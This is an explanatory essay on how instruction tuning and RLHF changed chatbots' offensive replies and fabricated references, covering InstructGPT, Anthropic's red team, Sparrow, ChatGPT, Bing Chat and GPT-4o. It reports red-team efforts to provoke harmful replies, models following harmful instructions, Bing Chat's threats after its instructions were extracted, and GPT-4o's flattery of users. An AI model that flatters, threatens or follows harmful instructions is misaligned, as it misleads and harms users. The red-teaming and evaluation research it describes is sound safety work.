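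Meta acted afterwards as if its mistake had been releasing Galactica. Its next major language model, Llama, was also a base model, but when it came out in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why access was restricted, LeCun cited the "vitriol" over Galactica. About a week after Llama's release, somebody posted a download link for its weights on 4chan.

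## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: offensive and harmful replies after tuning

By the time Meta closed the Galactica demo in November 2022, three other companies had tested how tuning affects a model's offensive replies. OpenAI published its comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 in March of that year. Anthropic followed with a red-teaming study, and DeepMind with a tuned chatbot called Sparrow. Each study compared a tuned model with an untuned one under the same conditions. Tay, Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica differed from one another in almost every way, so their public failures can't provide that comparison. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were testing their own models. They have since replaced those models, so the figures don't show how often today's chatbots give offensive replies.

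### Whose answers people preferred

OpenAI's contractors chose between InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers to requests from customers whose earlier requests had not gone into the training data. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3.

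GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because a base model may not continue a bare question with an answer. Two of the researchers therefore each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put in front of every request. The winning text helped GPT-3 considerably, but InstructGPT still won 71 percent of the comparisons.

The same contractors had also supplied InstructGPT's training data, so they might have preferred its replies because these reflected their own taste. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preference also held for requests that customers had written for GPT-3. For the largest model, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

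Preferences between answers mostly reflect usefulness. To measure offensiveness, the contractors marked whether each answer contained sexual or violent material, insulted a protected group or gave harmful advice. Such answers were so rare that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the models. They had also asked the contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required guessing how somebody might use the text.

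Even the base model seldom produced offensive replies to ordinary requests. OpenAI had admitted most of its customers at the time from a waiting list, which began with its own employees' contacts. They wanted stories, summaries and lists of ideas, and had no reason to provoke the model as 4chan users had provoked Tay.

### Toxic text, with and without instructions

Ouyang and colleagues tested for offensive text with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening lines for a model to continue. They chose 5,000 of these, spread evenly from least to most toxic, which raised every model's scores. The Perspective API, an automatic service, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The table gives the average scores of the 175-billion-parameter models.

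| Instruction | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning only | InstructGPT (with RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score and left GPT-3's unchanged. The researchers reported that InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 with this instruction, but its average score in their table is only 16 percent lower. Contractors who read continuations of 1,729 of the prompts also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when it was asked to be respectful, and about as toxic when it was not.

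When told to be biased, InstructGPT scored 40 percent higher for toxicity than GPT-3. The version with 6 billion parameters scored 0.512, almost double the 0.261 of a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced very toxic text even when the opening line was civil. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

The middle column shows that after instruction tuning alone, the model was less toxic than GPT-3 under all three conditions, so the jump to 0.400 came with RLHF. That fits the raters' instructions during training, which put helpfulness first even where a request might do harm. The researchers called the models' tendency to follow instructions even when this could cause harm perhaps their greatest limitation. The middle column may overstate the benefit of instruction tuning, however, because some of that model's low toxicity may come from very short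 or broken replies. Contractors found that its text followed on least well from the opening lines, and they liked it least.

Someone trying to get an offensive reply to screenshot would have found it easier with InstructGPT than with the untuned GPT-3. OpenAI could have used RLHF to train the model to refuse such requests, and the researchers said they planned to explore this.

### Two bias tests without a clear gain

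Ouyang and colleagues also ran modified versions of CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotyped sentences that Meta used on Galactica, and Winogender, which uses sentences about occupations and pronouns. Both consist of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as which group the sentence describes. The researchers turned the model's probabilities for the two sentences into shares that add up to 1. If one sentence has the share *p*, the score for the pair is its entropy in bits:

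$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose one sentence calls people from Eastfield thieves and another says the same of people from the next town. A model that gives both the same probability scores 1, the maximum, which counts as unbiased. If it splits the probability 92 to 8, it scores about 0.40.

Tuning barely changed the average scores on two bias benchmarks, where lower scores indicate more bias. GPT-3 averaged 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.735 on Winogender, while InstructGPT averaged 0.413 and 0.737. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT's CrowS-Pairs score fell to 0.243 and GPT-3's to 0.362, so by this measure InstructGPT became more biased than GPT-3.

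The measure is a poor guide to prejudice, though, because a model that leans 92 to 8 towards the stereotype gets the same score as one that leans 92 to 8 against it. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the instructed models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices matched the stereotype. The scores also can't be compared with Galactica's 60.5 percent, which is how often that model preferred the stereotyped sentence. The tests don't show that tuning either reduced or increased bias.

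The contractors' views may matter more for bias than for usefulness. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text affects a minority group, developers might give extra weight to the judgments of that group's members.

### Anthropic's red team

Unlike prompts from a dataset, people can respond to what a model says. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to Anthropic's models and try to get harmful or offensive replies. The workers made 38,961 attempts on four versions of the model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end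 they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

| Version | How the researchers made it | Result against the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model shown one sample conversation | Baseline |
| Prompted | Base model shown 14 sample conversations with helpful, honest and harmless replies | No clear difference from the plain version |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model chose the two least harmful | Hardest to provoke overall, but often evasive |
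| RLHF | The prompted model, trained to score well with the reward model | Harder to provoke as it grew, by the reward model's scores |

The failure of the prompted version surprised the researchers, because the same sample conversations had made Anthropic's models much less toxic in an earlier test that used fixed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that such prompts are less adversarial than a live conversation. OpenAI also measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, so its scores probably understate how toxic a determined person could have made either of its models.

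The result for RLHF depends on the measure. The reward model scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, and on that measure RLHF models became steadily harder to provoke as they got larger, while the other versions did not. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. RLHF trains a model to raise the reward model's score, so a good score is partly a result of the training, as the researchers acknowledged. The scores may reflect an improvement that the workers did not notice.

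The workers' ratings are weak evidence too. Three other people reread 1,000 of the conversations, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.32, or 0.49 when the question was only whether the attempt had succeeded. The workers rated about 35 percent of all attempts a success, but nearly half of those attempts were on the largest prompted model, so the figure is not a success rate for the tuned models.

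Comparing rejection sampling with RLHF helps separate the effects of filtering and tuning, which deployed chatbots combine. Both methods started from the prompted model and used the same reward model. Rejection sampling filtered the chatbot's replies before users saw them and left its parameters unchanged, while RLHF changed the parameters. In this experiment, filtering kept harmful replies from users at least as well as tuning did. It did better at the smaller model sizes, and the two methods had equal reward model scores at 52 billion parameters.

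Filtering took more computation because the model had to write 16 replies to deliver one. The replies that passed the filter also tended to be evasive, like those from the version of BlenderBot 3 trained on a single stock reply. RLHF takes more computation during training, but the model then needs to write each reply only once, so a company with millions of users has a good reason to prefer it even if filtering is equally safe.

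Neither method stopped harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues found many bad conversations with both versions. Attempts to elicit lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded more often than attempts at hate speech or bullying, perhaps because the misconduct is subtler. The red team's attempts were also less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 workers made some 80 percent of them, and some of those workers reused a template to earn money faster. Anthropic's own staff found ways to make the RLHF model offensive that don't appear in the crowdworkers' data. The models could also write computer code, but no crowdworker had asked them for harmful code.

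### Sparrow

With Sparrow, DeepMind tried to give raters a more definite standard than "harmful". Its researchers wrote a short set of rules, including bans on threats, hateful or insulting comments, and claiming to be a person. Study participants then talked to the bot and tried to trick it into breaking the rules. DeepMind used those conversations to train a separate "rule model" that flagged violations, and used this model in reinforcement learning along with an ordinary reward model for usefulness.

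After this training, participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8 percent of the time. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often when participants tried to make it do so. DeepMind wrote the rules, recruited the testers and reported the result. The rate covers more than offensive remarks. For example, BlenderBot 3's claim to be a Christian plumber would have counted as a violation.

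One commentator quoted in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* pointed out that a rule may be right in most cases but miss rarer, sensitive ones. Irving, who spoke for the project, said the aim was to scale up to many more rules, probably with detailed rules for particular cases under a few general ones. DeepMind called Sparrow a proof of concept and did not release it, so its 8 percent rule-breaking rate was never tested with the public.

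### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta took Galactica offline. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods on different data. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

The new data were conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, rewritten as dialogues. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the bot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated this process several times. InstructGPT had learned mainly from single requests, whereas ChatGPT also learned to reply in the middle of a conversation,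 where hostile users do much of their provoking.

OpenAI wrote that RLHF had brought "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures. It also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that its content filter would make mistakes.

That filter was separate from the language model and older than ChatGPT. OpenAI had released an improved version to outside developers in August (SiliconANGLE, 2022). OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a set of classifiers, built on GPT models, that detect sexual, hateful or violent text and text that promotes self-harm. In ChatGPT, OpenAI used them to warn users or block certain kinds of content. Two weeks after the launch, Albergotti (2022) reported in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* that OpenAI also had its own staff and outside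 workers monitoring content.

OpenAI still uses filters alongside tuning. According to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may warn a user, stop the model from responding, block the sharing of a chat or, rarely, ban an account. When ChatGPT declines to say something vile, the user often can't tell whether tuning or a filter is responsible.

### What users found in the first week

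On 4 December Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and computation at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of ChatGPT's replies on Twitter. He had asked it for short Python programs. According to The Intercept (2022), the output of a program for deciding whether a person should be tortured was yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Other programs used race and sex to classify people as good scientists, and determined that an African American boy's life should not be saved. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database differ on whether only white men or both white and Asian men were classified as good scientists. ChatGPT gave another user sexist song lyrics about women in laboratories.

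Anthropic's red-team data had lacked these requests for code. The filter may also have been bad at catching them. A program that returns "yes" for a list of countries contains no slur or threat, so a classifier trained on hateful prose could easily miss it. Meta's checks had missed BlenderBot 3's statistic about rich Jews because of the same weakness. OpenAI's raters had probably seen few such programs either, so the reward model would have learned little about them.

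Piantadosi's prompts, such as the torture question, were leading, and ChatGPT did refuse cruder provocations of the kind that had made Tay fail. For example, it declined to give the merits of Nazi ideology. OpenAI also changed some replies quickly. After an update, ChatGPT answered the question about scientists by saying that race and gender were not appropriate grounds for judging anyone. OpenAI did not explain how it made the change, and a fix for one well-known example is little evidence of how ChatGPT would answer the next.

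Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had found Galactica's biography of him mostly false, took this view in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM. He called the guardrails "only skin deep" and expected OpenAI to fix each embarrassing case as it came out while users kept finding others. His evidence was a set of striking individual replies, which show that a chatbot can fail but not how often. Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised* that OpenAI promised in February 2023 to reduce "glaring and subtle biases" in the bot.

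### Why ChatGPT stayed up

OpenAI had prepared the public for bad replies. It called ChatGPT's launch a research release, asked users to report problems, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services. It said it particularly wanted reports of harmful replies from ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke the bot. Meta had defended BlenderBot 3 on similar grounds four months earlier and had also kept its demo open.

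ChatGPT was also far more popular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had a million users by 5 December, in a tweet reproduced in Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News*. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million by January. People were using it for homework, emails and programming, and a company with that many users has a strong reason to repair the product instead of closing it. Popularity alone had not kept Lee Luda online, although it drew 750,000 people in three weeks. But Luda made hostile remarks in reply to ordinary questions, whereas most of ChatGPT's publicised failures came from people trying to provoke them.

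We can't tell from the screenshots whether ChatGPT gave offence less often than its predecessors, and OpenAI published no rate for it at launch. Meta's users had flagged 0.11 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate in its first days. If each of ChatGPT's first million users had one conversation with a dozen replies, that rate would have produced about 13,000 such replies in five days, more than enough for a week of news stories. Paid crowdworkers later found a rate of 1.1 percent in a sample of BlenderBot 3's replies, which would have meant about 130,000.

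### Gains for cooperative and for hostile users

Tuning made the models much more useful to cooperative users but only slightly less offensive, because their replies to those users were rarely offensive before tuning. The clearest improvement is that InstructGPT is more polite when instructed to be respectful, and a developer can give that instruction without the user seeing it. OpenAI's tests found no reduction in toxic text without the instruction.

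With hostile users, the effect of tuning ranged from worse replies to a threefold improvement. The training data probably explain most of the difference. InstructGPT's raters rewarded it for following instructions, so it became more toxic when asked to be. Anthropic and DeepMind trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke the model, and their raters marked the replies for harm. Meta's researchers reached the same conclusion with the small BlenderBot 3, which became safer only after they trained it on examples of when to decline. RLHF strengthens whatever the raters reward, so knowing that a chatbot was trained with RLHF isn't enough to tell how safe it is.

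Even a threefold improvement is modest protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt on Sparrow had an independent 8 percent chance of success, a person who made ten attempts would get at least one bad reply 57 percent of the time. Against the original model, at 24 percent per attempt, the figure would be 94 percent. With 25 attempts, Sparrow's figure would rise to 88 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and pass on what works, as 4chan users did with Tay within minutes. Tuning of this kind would prevent many embarrassing replies to casual troublemakers, but a crowd would still get a bad reply to share.

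## Made-up facts and references after tuning

Galactica's worst fault was making things up, which toxicity scores don't measure. OpenAI tested InstructGPT for this separately, using requests in which the user supplies a text, such as an article to summarise, and the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the text. Contractors found that GPT-3 added information in 41 percent of its answers, compared with 21 percent for InstructGPT. For both figures, Ouyang and colleagues pooled results from models of several sizes because of the size of their datasets.

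Raters can easily catch made-up facts in a summary. If a summary of a report on Eastfield's buses mentions a tram line, they only have to look for a tram in the report. An unfamiliar paper title takes much longer to check, and a busy rater may let it pass, so tuning probably helps less with references than with summaries.

InstructGPT improved less on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods that had also been used on Galactica. People judged its answers true and informative more often than GPT-3's, but the researchers called the improvement "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Some of the questions had been chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, and InstructGPT's lead was a couple of points smaller on the rest.

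Tuning helped GPT-4 much more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test. TruthfulQA also suits this kind of training because most raters can recognise a popular misconception.

### Confidence before and after tuning

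A chatbot's mistakes are less dangerous if its confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives an 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time.

OpenAI checked GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to answers with how often those answers were right. The base model was well calibrated, but the tuned model was much less so. OpenAI showed the difference in a chart without giving a number to summarize it, and did not say which part of the training caused it. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them, so the tuned model had not lost knowledge.

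Smaller experiments suggest that the damage comes from training on preferences or rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which developers had also trained on comparisons between answers. That training used direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF without a separate reward model.

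Ordinary training pushes a model to match the true odds, while training on a reward of one point for each right answer pushes it towards false certainty. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 70 percent of the time and answer B the rest. The penalty in ordinary training averages 0.61 if the model gives A a probability of 70 percent, and 1.39 if it gives A 99 percent. The reward averages 0.58 at 70 percent and 0.70 at 99 percent.

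In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on obscure factual questions in five families of models. Instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors as base models on answers they assigned a probability of at least 95 percent. The multiples are large partly because the base models made few such errors.

Tuned models keep some calibration, and further training can restore more of it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked how likely their answers were to be right, the probabilities they stated were better calibrated than their internal ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and compared fine-tuning them on correct answers with giving them more reinforcement learning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points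 after the fine-tuning and 13.5 after more reinforcement learning.

### Checking the references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on general subjects such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched library databases, Google and publishers' sites for all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55 percent of its 222 references, and GPT-4 had made up 18 percent of its 414.

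GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works per paper, so the number of fabricated references per paper fell from about 2.9 to 1.8, a smaller drop than in their share of all references. Nearly all the made-up articles were attributed to real journals. Among the references that did exist, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong date or volume number.

Both models were already tuned, so the fall from 55 to 18 percent doesn't measure the effect of tuning. Nobody seems to have tested a base model and its tuned version on the same requests for references. But the GPT-3.5 result shows that tuning had not stopped models from inventing references, as Galactica had. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, the free version invented more than half of the works it cited.

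In a larger audit of newer models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, apparently without web search, and looked for those references in three scholarly databases.

| Model | References given | Matched to a real work | Share not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 2,526 | 23.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 11.4% |
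| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,964 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 4,531 | 49.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 5,393 | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 6,023 | 28.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 3,592 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 4,120 | 48.3% |

These shares overstate fabrication somewhat, because Naser counted only close matches as real. When he had another model search the web for 75 borderline references, it found 71. It also found 8 of 75 references that had seemed fabricated after he checked his databases.

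GPT-5-mini did best partly because it gave fewer references. It gave fewer than half as many as GPT-4o-mini, and fewer real ones, but Naser couldn't match only 406 of them, compared with 3,542 for GPT-4o-mini. Its real references were also to better-known works, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 743. Anthropic's Haiku, by contrast, got worse from one version to the next.

Fabrication rates for the same model can differ widely between studies. Researchers quoted in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that GPT-4o-mini fabricated only 7.9 percent of 2,556 references on the treatment of hip fractures, less than a fifth of Naser's figure. The study itself found that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1 percent) on several orthopaedic guidelines, and that fewer than half of its references were correct in every detail. In *Accuracy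 Is Not Enough*, by contrast, a third of GPT-5's references on an orthopaedic exam were "fabricated or misrepresented", a category that includes real papers cited for claims that aren't in them.

### Why base models invent rare facts

The best-known explanation of why the problem persists comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They start with base models and make the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors.

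Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, nothing else in it helps to work out the date. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. They prove that, approximately,

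$$\text{error rate in writing} \geq 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

The exact version subtracts two corrections, which are small if wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. If a birthday never appears in the training text, sorting right dates from wrong ones is guesswork with an error rate of about 50 percent, so the model will almost always write a wrong date.

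A method from Alan Turing can estimate how often base models make up facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next such statement is about somebody new is then about 20 percent, so a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Much the same is true of references. Training text may mention a famous paper thousands of times and an obscure one once. In Naser's audit, 95.6 percent of the works that at least three models cited were real. He also describes a study in which GPT-4o made up 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders. The comparison with birthdays is imperfect, though, because titles follow patterns that help a model write convincing false ones.

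Some mathematicians might object to how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the theory's 2024 version, a fact was whatever could appear in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version mostly avoids this by starting from separate sets of valid and false statements.

### Why tuned models keep guessing

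The proof doesn't show that errors are inevitable. A program that stored some correct answers and replied "I don't know" to every other question would never be wrong. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score tuned models keeps them from saying "I don't know" more often. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for that reply.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30 percent chance of being right. Guessing on those 40 adds 12 right answers on average, for a score of 72 instead of the 60 it would get by answering "I don't know." A developer who picks the version with the higher score therefore picks the one that gives about 28 false answers.

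Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". The expected score for an answer with a probability *p* of being right is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which looks like a slip). The guessing model now scores 72 − 84, or −12, while the cautious one still scores 60.

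OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but it would score 47 points lower if each wrong answer were penalized by one point.

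Reinforcement learning can also reward models for saying "I don't know." In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for this significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

This supports the claim that incentives matter, but it doesn't show that public tests are the incentive responsible. RLHF rewards what raters prefer, and raters may like a confident answer whether or not any leaderboard exists. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much test scores influence what developers reward. Huang and colleagues blame the training itself, and propose limiting how far it can widen the gap between the preferred answer and the alternatives. The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably partly right.

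A chatbot that declines half of its users' questions may be honest and still lose those users to a competitor. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm it would do, which varies with the user and the task.

### Larger models, search and reasoning

Naser's audit suggests that larger models handle references better. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Scout, and GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano. A larger model can store more of the details that appear only a few times in its training text. Before RLHF, by contrast, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA.

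Search should help more, because the chatbot can copy a reference from a page it has found. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that searches the literature. They judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 to be fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references were vague mentions of guidelines. These samples are very small and cover a single surgical topic.

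Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested search on a larger scale, counting web addresses instead of papers. Their table lists about 23,000 addresses from ten systems, but their abstract gives the number as 53,090. They classed an address as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy. The share classed as invented ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for Google's "deep research" agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive missed.

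Models with search don't always copy their references from the results. OpenAI's deep research agent had an invention rate of only 3.5 percent, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Every dead link from four other OpenAI models led to an address with no archived copy, which suggests that the models had made up the addresses. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, whose rates of invalid references ranged from 14 to 95 percent, and found that online search had no consistent effect.

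Checking references after writing them works better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address is live, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. A live link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

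Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps when the answer can be worked out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't recover a paper title that a model hasn't stored. In the *GhostCite* tests, prompting models to reason step by step made no consistent difference to their references, and o4-mini, which had a 75 percent error rate on SimpleQA, is a reasoning model.

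## Bing Chat in 2023, GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: tuned chatbots that still failed in public

Between 2023 and 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each had to change a chatbot quickly because of what it was writing to users. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies, which did not publish the data behind their explanations.

| Chatbot | What users saw | Company's explanation | Fix | Time to fix | Withdrawal? |
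|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Hostile and possessive replies | Long chats confused the model, which also copied users' tone | Limit of five exchanges per chat | 10 days after launch | No |
| ChatGPT with the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and support for bad ideas | Several training changes, including a reward for users' approval | Return to the previous version | About five days after the rollout began | Yes, of the update |
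| Grok on X, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler and other antisemitic posts | Instructions that made the bot follow the tone of earlier posts | Frozen account, then removal of the instructions | About 16 hours | Yes, of the update |

### Bing Chat, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft (2023) said at the launch that it needed real-world feedback to improve its models, much as Meta had said of BlenderBot 3.

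Hostile replies began circulating within days. The programmer Simon Willison collected some of them in a post titled "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The bot had written that line to a student who had published its confidential instructions, after a web search turned up his tweets about them. The post drew over a million visitors, according to Willison's *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the bot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Researchers and journalists also got it to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

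About a week into the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 percent of the ratings on the bot's answers were positive. It also acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, the bot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

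Both causes make sense for a language model. At each turn, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model writes what comes next. After 15 exchanges, much of that text is the bot's own earlier replies, so if one of them was petulant, another petulant reply fits the pattern. But length can't explain everything, because in the student's case the provocation came from a web page the bot had looked up, which could happen at the start of a chat.

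On 17 February Microsoft limited each chat to five exchanges (a question and its reply) and each user to 50 exchanges a day. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's input. Microsoft defended the limit by saying that the vast majority of people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in estimating how many chats the limit would cut short, because 50 messages make 25 exchanges, five times the new limit. The company didn't say how many chats ran to six or more exchanges.

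After users complained, Microsoft relaxed the limit in stages. Five days later, it announced in *The new Bing and Edge* that it would also test a choice between more precise and more creative answers. The company raised the limit to six exchanges per chat and 60 a day, and said it wanted to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 8 March it allowed 10 per chat and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*. The limit per chat was still below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began.

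The limit did not change the model's parameters, and Microsoft kept the preview open. When Microsoft opened Bing Chat to more people in May 2023, it said that testing the chatbot with the public was critical to its success.

Bing Chat may not have been a fully tuned chatbot. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the preview had run on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it had customised for search. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes RLHF, but Microsoft's posts about the preview don't discuss the model's training. Neither company seems to have said how much RLHF the February version had.

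Some outsiders guessed, on circumstantial evidence, that Microsoft had rushed out a model fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, had been public for over two months without a comparable series of threats and declarations of love. Bing Chat also copied the tone of the conversation so far, as base models do. But tuned models can do this too, and RLHF might not have helped much in a two-hour chat if the training had mostly covered single requests, as InstructGPT's had. The hostile replies are therefore weak evidence for or against the guess.

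### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI definitely tuned GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT since May 2024, by training it on ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update meant to improve the chatbot's personality, and it finished the release the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users.

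The new version of GPT‑4o praised almost anything. In one widely shared exchange, it treated a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as a brilliant business idea. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly flattering or agreeable". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

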